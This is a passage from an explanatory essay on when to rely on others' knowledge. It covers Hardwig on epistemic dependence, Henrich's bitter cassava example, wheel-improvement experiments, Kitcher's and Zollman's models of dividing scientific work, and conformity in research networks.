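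McCammon described his conclusions as preliminary and said that accident data could show only correlations. *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education* argues that people who adopted his ideas overlooked these limitations, and that educators define the supposed traps too vaguely for them to be much use.

Better accident records would not entirely solve the problem, because motives are hard to see. The NZ Mountain Safety Council's *Would I do this if I were here alone* (2023) notes that investigators have to rely on witnesses and can't identify conformity unless the person concerned has mentioned it. A better test would follow all the groups that reached a slope on the same day, including those that turned back, and ask each beforehand how dangerous they thought it was.

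## How does relying on others let a society divide the work of knowing?

A skier who ignores the other groups on a slope still depends on many people. She has read a forecast by someone who studied the snow, and she carries a rescue beacon that engineers designed and tested. She could check some of this work herself, but not all of it. In this division of cognitive labour, people investigate different things and rely on one another's results, which lets a society use far more knowledge than any one member could acquire.

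### Why nobody can check everything

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some of the things he believes without the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He also doubts that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity, because he struggled with first-year calculus.

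Hardwig thinks these beliefs can still be rational. If a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, and her patient has good reasons to think she does, then he has good reasons to accept the diagnosis, even if he couldn't follow the doctor's reasons. If such beliefs weren't rational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

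His main example is a 1983 physics paper on charmed particles, which are short-lived. It had 99 authors, and one of them, William Bugg, told him roughly how much work the paper had taken.

| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| Building equipment and improving the accelerator | 50 person-years |
| Collecting the data | 50 person-years |
| Analysing about a third of the data | 60 person-years |

If the rest of the analysis went at the same pace, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years. The physicists found 47 of the events they were looking for in more than two million photographs. Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years, so a physicist working alone would have finished centuries too late.

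Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, and none could have revised physical theory if their results required it. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

According to Hardwig, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, which Locke would have denied, or such a team knows the result although no individual member does. In either case, someone who has to act on the result needs to know how reliable it is. If it depends on four people's work, and each is independently right 95% of the time, all four will be right only about 81% of the time. Yet scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks wrong.

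Hardwig also denies that the patient's reasons are evidence for the diagnosis, because the case for it is no stronger after the patient hears it. The case is no stronger for the doctor, who already has the test results. But the patient doesn't have them, so by Bayes' theorem he should become more confident in the diagnosis when he hears her opinion.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient can object to a doctor's opinion, but only someone with her training can judge whether the objection is good. The patient may still refuse to defer to her if he has reason to think she is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for a colleague. Such suspicions matter less to other doctors, who can test her argument directly.

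### Acting on a signal without knowing the reason

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argues that scientific knowledge is only part of what a society uses. People also need to know about particular circumstances, such as which ship is leaving half empty or which machine is standing idle. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and is soon out of date. Officials lose much of it when they turn it into statistics, because they have to group together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek therefore thinks the people on the spot should make the decisions that depend on it.

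Those people still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thinks they can learn enough from prices. His example is a shortage of tin. Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises. A manufacturer who has never heard of the mine starts packing some of her food in glass jars. This raises the demand for glass, so other people economise on glass too. It makes no difference to the manufacturer whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

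Like the woman who followed the commuters, the manufacturer benefits from knowledge she doesn't have, but she isn't copying anyone, and the higher price gives her a motive to save tin as well as information about it. A price can move by small amounts, so one trader's evidence may affect it even when most traders disagree, whereas the third visitor in a cascade reveals nothing by boarding the same tram as everyone else.

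A price can mislead someone who doesn't know the reason for it. If tin is expensive only because speculators are copying one another, a manufacturer will cut back on it unnecessarily. Hayek accepts that people's adjustments to prices are never perfect, and that prices work less well when they are slow to change. He sees the same reliance on other people's knowledge in language and custom, where people constantly use "formulas, symbols, and rules whose meaning we do not understand".

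### What copying contributes

Copying helps people divide the work of finding things out. Suppose a village has fifty households and fifty practical questions to settle each year, such as which seed suits which field, and each question takes ten days to investigate. A household that copied nobody would need 500 days to answer them all, so it would have to leave most unanswered.

If each household investigates one question and spends half a day copying each of the other 49 answers, it has all 50 answers in less than 35 days. If it spent 40 days on its own question, it would still finish in about 65. Copying spreads each household's results and gives each household time to become good at one thing.

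In Rogers' model, copiers gained nothing in the long run because they stopped producing new information. The villagers avoid this problem as long as every household investigates something. But a household that investigated nothing would save another ten days or so, and if enough households did that, the village would run short of answers worth copying. The people who investigate therefore need some reward, such as payment or respect.

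Copying can also preserve a useful practice that nobody fully understands. A household that gave up everything it couldn't explain would lose such practices, though it would also get rid of some useless ones.

### How people make bitter cassava safe

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made one such practice famous in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces much of his argument. Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that feeds people in many dry or infertile places, but its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. According to *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, the Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon may prefer these varieties because they yield more.

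Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash cassava roots, separating them into liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* explains that crushing the root breaks open its cells, which brings the main toxic compound into contact with an enzyme that breaks it down. The women make the food safe without knowing this chemistry.

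Henrich imagines a mother who wants to simplify cassava processing, which takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day. She finds that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents vomiting, so she drops the other steps. Years later, her family develops the symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning. She couldn't have learned about the danger by watching her neighbours, because they had all processed their cassava properly. Henrich calls such a practice causally opaque, meaning its followers can't readily tell what each step does.

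In *Konzo*, Nzwalo and Cliff (2011) describe konzo as a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs, and sometimes the arms, of people who eat poorly processed bitter cassava and too little protein. In Kahemba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, women are supposed to soak the roots for three or four nights. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that shortcuts are common there during droughts and when trade in cassava is brisk, and that up to 20% of people in some villages reportedly have konzo.

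These outbreaks show that the processing matters, but not that people must follow it blindly. A reader comment on Mercier and Morin's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* quotes the physician Hans Rosling on an outbreak he investigated in 1981. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but poor farmers who had sold all their processed cassava at unusually high prices came home so hungry that they ate the roots straight from the field.

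Mercier and Morin object to Henrich's explanation of why the Tukanoans keep to their method. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The last step is only a wait. Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich had used, told them that waiting gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture people prefer. A Tukanoan woman may therefore have a good reason to wait, even if she has never heard of chronic poisoning.

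Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may have learned to like the taste because everyone around them already made bread that way. They suggest offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures to see which they prefer. Either way, copying passes on a method that no single person would easily have invented. But if people keep the last step only for the taste, a quicker recipe with the same flavour could replace it and expose them to cyanide.

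Henrich also cites experiments in which children and adults watch someone open a box using several steps, some of them pointless. They tend to copy the pointless steps too, even when they are alone and the experimenters have told them not to. However, an extra tap on a box takes only a second, so these experiments don't show that people would keep up a task that took hours every day without seeing its purpose.

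He also thinks people can benefit from not understanding a custom. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. If caribou avoid places where they have met hunters, hunting at random may work best, and the cracks were probably random. Hunters who knew this might have gone back to trusting their hunches. This is only a possible explanation of the ritual. A custom can also survive because it does no harm or because people punish anyone who abandons it.

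### Better wheels without better understanding?

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi reported a laboratory test of whether people could improve a device without understanding it better. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that slid in or out. Weights near the hub made the wheel easier to spin, and placing some of the weight high on one side gave it a better start.

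The students worked in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five tries, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. Afterwards they took a ten-question test, predicting in each question which of two wheels would be faster.

On their last try, the first students' wheels took an average of about 29 seconds to roll down the track. The fifth students' wheels took about 25 seconds, close to the minimum of about 23. But the average test score hardly changed, from 4.6 out of 10 for the first students to 4.5 for the fifth.

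In another fourteen chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most theories dealt with only one of the two factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other one worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of designs.

A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak repeated part of the experiment but found that understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that the Lille test had offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. The Lyon team removed that option and wrote longer tests. The option would have lowered scores in every generation, so it isn't obvious why it would have hidden an improvement. The longer tests may have mattered more, because a ten-question test can easily miss a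 small change.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment with ninety participants in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Wheels again got faster, and the written theories improved from the first generation to the fourth. Scores on the ten-question test were unrelated to wheel speed or the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

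The better theories are not clear evidence of better understanding either. In Gothenburg, everyone after the first person in each chain had read their predecessor's theory, so people could have copied and improved a good explanation just as they copied and adjusted a good wheel.

In all three experiments, designs improved as people passed them on, but the results differed on how much understanding improved too. Even in Lille, the students had sensible hunches about where to put the weights. Interviews with skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, suggest that they also understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others.

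### Finding someone worth copying

People get more from copying if they choose well whom to copy. Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argue in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that natural selection favoured learners who copied the most successful people. Because a beginner has to spend a long time close to an expert to learn a difficult skill, learners evolved a tendency to flatter and defer to experts in return for access.

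If Henrich and Gil-White are right, prestige helps solve the village's problem with households that investigate nothing, because it rewards people for knowing something useful. It also helps newcomers, who can't compare everyone's last ten harvests but can quickly see whose advice the other farmers ask for.

Success is a less reliable sign of skill than it looks. Suppose one farmer in ten uses a better method, which gives a good harvest in 60% of years instead of 40%. A farmer who has had good harvests in five years out of five has only about a 46% chance of using the better method. Learners may also copy the wrong things, such as a successful farmer's hat. And if people defer to him mainly because others do, his following can grow like a cascade and be weak evidence of how well he farms.

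It also helps to know who is likely to know what, and even young children have some grasp of this. Donna Lutz and Frank Keil (2002) asked children aged three to five whether a doctor or a car mechanic would know more about various things. Even the youngest did well on questions about the experts' usual work, and the older ones could also answer less familiar questions about living things and machines. Harris and Lawson (2021), in *What we should do is…*, cite this study as evidence that by age five, children take expertise into account when deciding whom to trust.

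A child who knows only that a doctor understands bodies can already take many questions to the right person. Adults do much the same when they ask their own doctor to recommend a heart specialist. As Hardwig points out, they are still relying on experts, since they use one expert to choose another.

### Choosing between experts

Sometimes two experts disagree about a question that a layperson can't judge herself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests five kinds of evidence she could use to decide which of them to trust, though each has weaknesses.

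| What she can look at | Why it may mislead her |
|---|---|
| How well each expert argues and answers the other's objections | The better debater may be wrong |
| How many other experts agree with each | They may not have judged independently |
| What qualified assessors think of them, including their credentials | Both may be well qualified |
| Whether either has a bias or a financial interest | Both may have one, and a biased expert can be right |
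| How often each has been right before | She may be unable to tell who was right |

Track records are probably the most useful of these when a layperson can check them. Goldman points out that a claim she cannot judge at one time can be easy to check later. Someone who has no idea how to predict an eclipse can go outside on the day and see whether it happens. Such checks are harder when an expert advises on something that happens once, or when the results take decades to appear.

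Goldman warns against simply counting experts. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his word, just as a visitor who would board any tram the first visitor took adds no evidence about which one goes to the castle. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea but argues that opinions can add evidence without being independent. For example, a follower who chose the guru after carefully comparing several people's records provides some evidence that he is reliable, though a follower born into his sect provides much less.

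*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper, doubts that a layperson can reliably reach a better-justified opinion by judging conflicting experts. Hardwig, who is almost as pessimistic, thinks she should suspend judgement when the best experts disagree or, if she has to act, admit that she is choosing on some other basis. But many disagreements are not between equally good experts. If one of two doctors sells the treatment he recommends and no other doctor supports him, Goldman's evidence should be enough to choose between them.

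### When to follow the majority and when to follow a specialist

Following the majority works well for questions where most people have useful experience of their own. Villagers who use a ford every week soon learn from their mistakes whether it is passable after rain. If each of them is right more often than not and they judge independently, Condorcet's theorem implies that the majority of a large enough group will be right more often than a specialist who is right 90% of the time.

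Technical questions are different because most people have either no relevant experience or experience that misleads them. Many people would judge a mole by whether it hurts, but a dangerous one may be painless. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, asking more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so a specialist is a far better guide. Levy thinks people already make this distinction and ignore the majority when experts disagree with it on a technical question.

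Cassava shows that the line isn't always clear. Whether a root will cause paralysis years later is a technical question, yet the Tukanoans get the right answer by following common practice. A practice may last for many generations partly because families who used it stayed healthy. A new food fashion has no such history, even if just as many people follow it.

A specialist's authority also has limits. In two experiments with about 570 people, Harris and Lawson compared how people responded to experts' factual claims and to their recommendations. The results were mixed, but where there was a significant difference, people deferred more to the factual claims. In one example, a physician said either that MDMA reduces depression and anxiety, or that the country should decriminalise it for that reason. People could sensibly believe her about the symptoms but doubt her about the law, since drug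 policy also depends on things physicians don't specialise in.

When specialists disagree, it can still make sense to follow the majority. The majority's agreement is better evidence if its members have tried different approaches.

### Mistaking other people's knowledge for one's own

People who rely on others can misjudge how much they know themselves. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. When people rated their understanding again, most gave themselves lower marks. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

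Ratings fell much less when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts, such as the capitals of countries, or about the plots of films. This suggests that people didn't lower their ratings simply because any hard test makes them feel less sure of themselves. People seem to know fairly well whether they can recall a capital, but they confuse being able to use a zip with knowing how it works.

Other people's knowledge may contribute to this illusion. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about invented discoveries, such as a rock that glowed without any source of light. People who read that scientists could explain a phenomenon said they understood it slightly better, even though they hadn't seen the explanation. The effect disappeared when the explanation was secret. This suggests that people were counting knowledge they thought they could get as partly their own, rather than inferring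 that anything scientists had explained was probably easy to understand.

This mistake usually does little harm, because someone who can't explain how a toilet works can still flush it or call a plumber. It matters more when people decide whether to overrule a specialist or change an inherited practice. Henrich's imaginary mother thought she knew what the processing was for, and she was right that it removed the bitterness. Trying to explain what each step did might have made her notice that she didn't know why the starch had to sit for two days.

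## How does conformity affect a community's chance of finding the truth?

In the village, each household investigated a different question. Scientists often work on the same question as many others, so it matters how they divide themselves among the possible approaches. They can divide themselves badly even if each makes a sensible choice.

### When everyone picks the best method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it or guess and build models. They all agree that an individual has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

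Suppose ten chemists each use one of two methods, and exactly one of the methods works. The first has a 60% chance of being the one that works, and the second has a 40% chance. Each chemist who uses the working method has an independent 50% chance of finding the answer, so if n chemists use it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

| People on the first method | People on the second | Chance that the group finds the answer |
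|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% |
| 6 | 4 | 97% |
| 5 | 5 | 97% |

A tenth person working on the first method raises the group's chance of finding the truth by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but would raise it by twenty points by working on the second method.

The four people working on the second method can agree that the first is more likely to work and still think somebody should try the second. Kitcher's example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

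### Getting people onto the less promising method

A selfless chemist might volunteer for the second method, but Kitcher makes the more surprising claim that selfish chemists might divide themselves up just as well. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten use the first method, each has a 6% chance of the prize. Anyone who switches to the second alone has a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5). So chemists keep switching until six are on the first method and four are on the second. Each then has a chance of between 9% and 10%, and nobody can improve their chance by switching.

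The prize works because only one person can win it. If every chemist who found the answer received the same payment, each would have a 30% chance of being paid using the first method and a 20% chance using the second, whatever the others did, so all ten would choose the first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival was days behind. He argues that the rule suits science particularly well because discovering the same thing again usually brings society little extra benefit.

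Self-interest does not always produce a good division, though. If the second method had only a 5% chance of being right, three people working on it would raise the group's chance from 95% to about 99%. But someone who switched alone would have a 2.5% chance of winning the prize, compared with 9.5% for staying, so nobody would switch.

A method may also need several people to produce anything. Suppose each method needs a team of at least four, and a team of that size is certain to succeed if its method works. A person who leaves the first method on their own then has no chance of the prize, but if four leave together, everyone's chance rises from 6% to 10%. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can be useful because their students have to follow when they change direction. Some obedience within laboratories can therefore lead the wider community to try more methods.

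Kitcher also assumes that chemists can recognise a correct answer. Real discoveries often need checking, but the priority rule gives no credit to the second person to reach an answer, so nobody has a reason to check. *Novelty versus Replicability* makes this objection to both Kitcher and Strevens, arguing that the rule systematically discourages scientists from repeating one another's work. The objection doesn't undermine the case for dividing people among methods, but it suggests that some of the credit should go to those who test other people's answers.

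### Can researchers share too much?

Kitcher's chemists choose a method once, whereas Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, considers people who choose repeatedly as results come in. He uses a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

In his example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses whichever treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but by bad luck both get results that are 1.5 times as likely if it is worse than if it is better.

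If all four see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls from 66% to 46%. Everyone then uses the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. Results this bad would occur 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been 56% sure of the new treatment and would have tried it again.

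The group in this example can go wrong because people stop collecting evidence about a treatment once they stop believing in it, and members of a group that shares all its results tend to stop at the same time. Nobody conforms or reasons badly, and the two results are independent.

Zollman simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers trying to identify the better treatment. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds a central person who exchanges results with everybody, and in a complete network everybody exchanges results. The ring settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six people and found the same pattern. Among the networks of six, a slightly more reliable network could take much longer to settle.

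After discouraging results for the new treatment, about four times as many people changed their minds in a complete network of six, where everyone is connected to everyone else, as in the most reliable network. If only one person was still testing the new treatment, that person was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round in the complete network.

Zollman prefers this solution to Kitcher's because nobody has to pursue a prize by working on a theory they think is wrong. He later found that stubbornness could have the same effect as isolation, since people who start with strong opinions don't abandon a theory after one bad result. But a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected could keep disagreeing almost indefinitely.

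A standard historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954, Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in samples from more than a thousand patients, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the theory in the 1980s and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. It is disputed whether Palmer's report was what held the research back.

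### How often does isolation help?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) point out that Zollman had made the better treatment extremely hard to identify, because his old treatment worked 50% of the time and his new one 50.1%. In about 46% of trials with 1,000 patients each, the new treatment would cure fewer than half the patients. If the new treatment worked 55% of the time, that would happen in fewer than one trial in a thousand.

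Rosenstock and her colleagues reran the model with success rates for the new treatment of between 50.1% and 70%, groups of 4 to 100 researchers and trials of up to 6,000 patients. The ring did better than the complete network only when the group was small, the trials were small and the treatments were nearly equal. Otherwise, having fewer links only slowed the researchers down.

Isolation helps only when the two treatments are so similar that choosing the worse one does little harm, which greatly weakens the practical case for keeping researchers apart. In Zollman's example, choosing the worse treatment would mean one fewer cure per thousand patients. Bigger trials would also make a run of misleading results less likely, without keeping researchers from seeing each other's results.

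People may also stop testing because they can leave it to others. Zollman's researchers never do this, because they always use the treatment that looks best at the moment. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022), in *Experimentation in Networks*, model people who think ahead and learn from their own and their neighbours' successes. In their model, people experiment less when there are more links, so the group collects less information in total. The same problem arises with Rogers' copiers, but here some copying does make people better off. They do best with a moderate number of links, because discoveries hardly spread when there are very few.

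### When researchers want to fit in

So far, the researchers have cared only about results or prizes. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, add a wish to do what one's colleagues do. If a of a researcher's neighbours used treatment A in the last round and b of them used B, she values the two treatments as follows:

value of A = expected success rate of A + k(a − b)

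value of B = expected success rate of B + k(b − a)

k measures how much a doctor cares about matching her colleagues. Suppose all five of her colleagues use A, and she expects A to work 50% of the time and B 55%. If k is 0.001, A is worth 0.505 to her and B 0.545, so she uses B. If k is 0.01, A is worth 0.55 and B 0.50, so she uses A.

This is normative influence, because the doctor still believes that B is better. Seeing enough of her results with B would have changed her colleagues' minds, but she never produces any. The evidence is missing because nobody dared to collect it, even though everyone in the model shares their data honestly and fully.

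Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten in random networks, where treatment A succeeded 50% of the time and treatment B 55%. The whole group settled on B in 96% of runs when k, the weight given to conformity, was 0.0005, but in only 55% when k was 0.1.

A k of 0.1 is very high. For someone whose five neighbours all use A, fitting in then matters as much as the difference between a treatment that always works and one that never does. People who care that much about matching one another will all choose the same treatment, but which one they choose is almost a matter of luck. The more treatments there are, the less likely they are to land on the best one. When k was 0.5 and there were five treatments, groups found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random. Groups that didn't care about conformity found it more than 88% of the time.

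An onlooker could mistake this uniform behavior for agreement. When k was 1, 99% of the simulations had everyone using the same treatment, but only about 16% had everyone also believing it was the better one.

The arrangement of the network mattered much more when people wanted to conform. With k at 0.1, rings settled on the better treatment 87% of the time and wheels only 57%. In a ring, a person on the border between users of A and users of B has one neighbour of each kind, so the pressures cancel out and she follows the evidence. The person at the centre of a wheel has the most influence but is also under the most pressure to conform. Two close-knit groups joined by a single link often ended up using different treatments permanently. The person linking them could learn from the other group that B was better, but if she kept using A to fit in, her own group never found out.

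Weatherall and O'Connor compare this with the early history of smallpox inoculation in England. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had seen the practice in Turkey and had her son inoculated there. Her physician, Charles Maitland, had overseen the procedure and knew that it worked, but was still reluctant to perform it in front of other English physicians. It spread quickly among the nobility after Princess Caroline had two of her daughters inoculated in 1722. She had great influence over others but was under less pressure to copy them than the person at the centre of a wheel is.

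Their other example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made student doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands. About 10% of the clinic's patients had been dying of childbed fever. The death rate fell sharply after the handwashing began, but other doctors rejected the practice. Conformity may have contributed to this rejection, but Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that those doctors may also have sincerely disbelieved Semmelweis, because his explanation didn't fit their theories of disease or because they thought he was a crank.

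Conformity can also help a community. Weatherall and O'Connor discuss an earlier model by Zollman in which each person receives one piece of private evidence and then hears only other people's opinions. Adopting the majority opinion is then their only way to combine what they know, and it often makes them more accurate, for the same reason that Condorcet's juries work. Scientists who can read one another's data have less need to conform.

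In another exception, strong conformity could improve the group's choices in complete networks if researchers occasionally ignored their colleagues and used the treatment they believed in. Conformity slowed agreement, and the occasional lapses gave researchers with unpopular but correct beliefs a chance to produce evidence for them.

### Groups searching for good solutions

Real people don't follow one fixed rule, so experiments can turn out differently from models. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online games in which groups of sixteen people searched a map for hidden oil. Each player could see where three others had drilled and how much they had earned. News of a good location spread through the whole group quickly in some networks and slowly in others.

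People in groups did better on average than people searching alone because knowledge of good locations spread. Fast networks did better than slow ones, although earlier research had suggested that slow networks would do best on problems that need a lot of exploring. How much people explored also depended on their network, an effect that a model with a fixed rule for exploring would not capture.

This result counts against the idea that slow communication is generally good for groups, but it isn't a direct test of Zollman's claim. Every player had three neighbours, so Mason and Watts varied the arrangement of the links but not their number. The players could also rely on what they copied, since a location that scored well for one person would score well for another, whereas the simulated researchers in Zollman's model had to judge treatments from results that were partly due to chance.

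The best way to copy others may also depend on how well connected a group is. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's 2016 account of a study of such problems, reports that well-connected groups did better when members adopted the most common solution, while less connected groups did better when members copied the best one. A likely reason is that only one person has a good solution at first. People who copy the best performer adopt it at once and may stop looking for anything better, whereas people who follow the majority wait until several others have it. In a well-connected group, following the majority can therefore leave more time for exploring.

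In a model from *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), people can copy better performers or work together on new solutions. Groups whose members only copied often did worse than people working independently. Groups that mostly copied did best in networks that spread solutions slowly, while groups that mostly collaborated did best in networks with many links, because each new contact could contribute ideas that nobody would have had alone.

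### Paying people to be right

Rewarding people for being right can fail to help a group find the truth. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026) explain why in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*. In their model, each person sees only one of the factors that determine an outcome, and people tend to imitate others who earn more.

Suppose a good harvest depends on rainfall, soil and seed, with rainfall mattering slightly more than either of the other two. If farmers are paid for how accurately they each predict the harvest, those who watch the rain will earn the most and the rest will copy them. Once everyone is watching the rain, the group is right only about 70% of the time. If a third of them watched each factor and they added up their predictions, the group would almost always be right.

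Wang and colleagues consider a different reward, for people who were right when the group was wrong. The more people watch the rain, the less anyone gains by joining them, so the group keeps watching all three factors even though people still imitate whoever earns most. Like Kitcher's prize, this reward makes it profitable to do what too few others are doing.

Adding up opinions doesn't work on every problem. If a crop thrives only in places that are warm and wet or cool and dry, knowing just the temperature or just the rainfall doesn't help predict where it will grow, and neither does adding together opinions based on each. Wang and colleagues found that a population could solve such problems if people voted in separate groups and the groups' verdicts then went to a second vote, much as in a simple artificial neural network. People earned rewards only when their opinion could have changed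 their group's verdict. A moderate number of groups worked best. With only one group there was no second vote, and in very small groups people had too few others to learn from.

These are simulations with invented rewards. To pay people this way, someone would have to find out the right answer afterwards and know how everyone had voted, which is rarely possible with a scientific theory.

### Copying answers and copying choices

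The models differ on how many links a group should have, but their results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish copying someone's finished answer from copying their choice of what to investigate. Kitcher's example of ten chemists illustrates this distinction.

| What the chemists do | Average number who end up with the answer |
|---|---|
| Divide six and four, but accept nobody else's answer | 2.6 |
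| All choose the first method, and accept any answer that someone finds | 6.0 |
| Divide six and four, and accept any answer that someone finds | 9.7 |

Copying an answer spreads what one person has found to everyone else, but if everyone copies the same choice of method, nobody tries the alternatives and there may be no answer to spread. A cascade harms later observers by hiding what earlier people knew, whereas copying methods can keep anyone from gaining the knowledge at all.

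The distinction is less sharp when results are uncertain. Zollman's researchers shared only data, yet they all dropped the same treatment because of it. An early result suggests an answer, but it also influences what researchers study next. A community can safely share it if someone keeps testing the alternative, whether out of stubbornness, for credit or because a funder pays for it.

It can also be hard to copy one thing without the other. For example, in *Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity*, Marković, Aljadeff and colleagues (2023) hid seeds under paper covers for house sparrows to find. Covers with a certain colour and covers with a certain shape were equally likely to hide food. In each group, four trained birds opened only one of these two kinds, and two untrained birds then joined them.

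In an earlier version of the experiment, the newcomers already knew how to open covers. They turned to the kind that the trained birds ignored, where there was less competition. Birds in these mixed groups found more food than birds in uniform groups. In the 2023 version, the newcomers also had to learn how to open covers. Most of them kept opening the same kind as the trained birds, even after they had done better with the other kind.

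## How can one tell when to follow others?

Suppose a man comes to an unfamiliar bay and sees thirty people swimming. Their presence is evidence that the water is safe only if fewer of them would swim on a dangerous day. He can't measure how many would stay out, but he can ask five questions to help him judge.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did they look for themselves? | They came separately and checked the water | They came on one coach and followed the guide |
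| Would they notice a problem and show it? | They can spot a dangerous current and would get out | They can't see the current, or are hiding their worry |
| Do they want what he wants? | They are ordinary bathers | They are strong swimmers looking for rough water |
| Do they learn from their mistakes? | They swim here all year | They arrived yesterday |
| Could someone have staged the scene? | Nobody gains if he swims | He is looking at a hotel's advertisement |

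If someone may have staged the scene, reassuring answers to the other questions are little help, because the same person could have arranged those too. Experience is most useful when mistakes are frequent and obvious, and much less useful when the danger is rare, as on the avalanche slope.

Andrew Alexandra (2014), reviewing David Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, cites research which found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more so as they circulate. There is often good reason to trust them: staff care whether the rumour is true, several of them usually know something relevant, and in a small, stable workplace they know who is unreliable.

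Coady thinks that rumours usually deserve more belief the further they spread, because people don't pass on the implausible ones. Alexandra replies that people with false beliefs find false rumours plausible. In medieval Europe, for example, anti-Semites readily believed the false rumour that Jews murdered Christian children for their blood. How far a rumour has spread can be good evidence of its truth in an office but worthless elsewhere.

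### When are two opinions independent?

It is often hard to tell whether people have judged independently. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a woman who tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people go by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. She says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male.

An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, even if each of the millions discovered the strut method independently, because one of the methods has failed on this chicken and nothing suggests which. Barnett proposes a test for such cases. A second person's opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first person's opinion could have been certain in advance that the second would agree.

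Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective. People can each decide for themselves and still all have the same perspective. Wright argues that both kinds of independence make a group less likely to agree on a mistake, because they give it a greater variety of critical viewpoints.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, point out that two doctors who give the same diagnosis may have read the same test results, talked to each other or had similar training. The agreement sounds the same to the patient in each case, but the best way to check it differs. If the doctors relied on one test, it would help to repeat it or run another. If they talked, it would help to see a doctor who hasn't heard their opinion, and if they had similar training, one who trained elsewhere.

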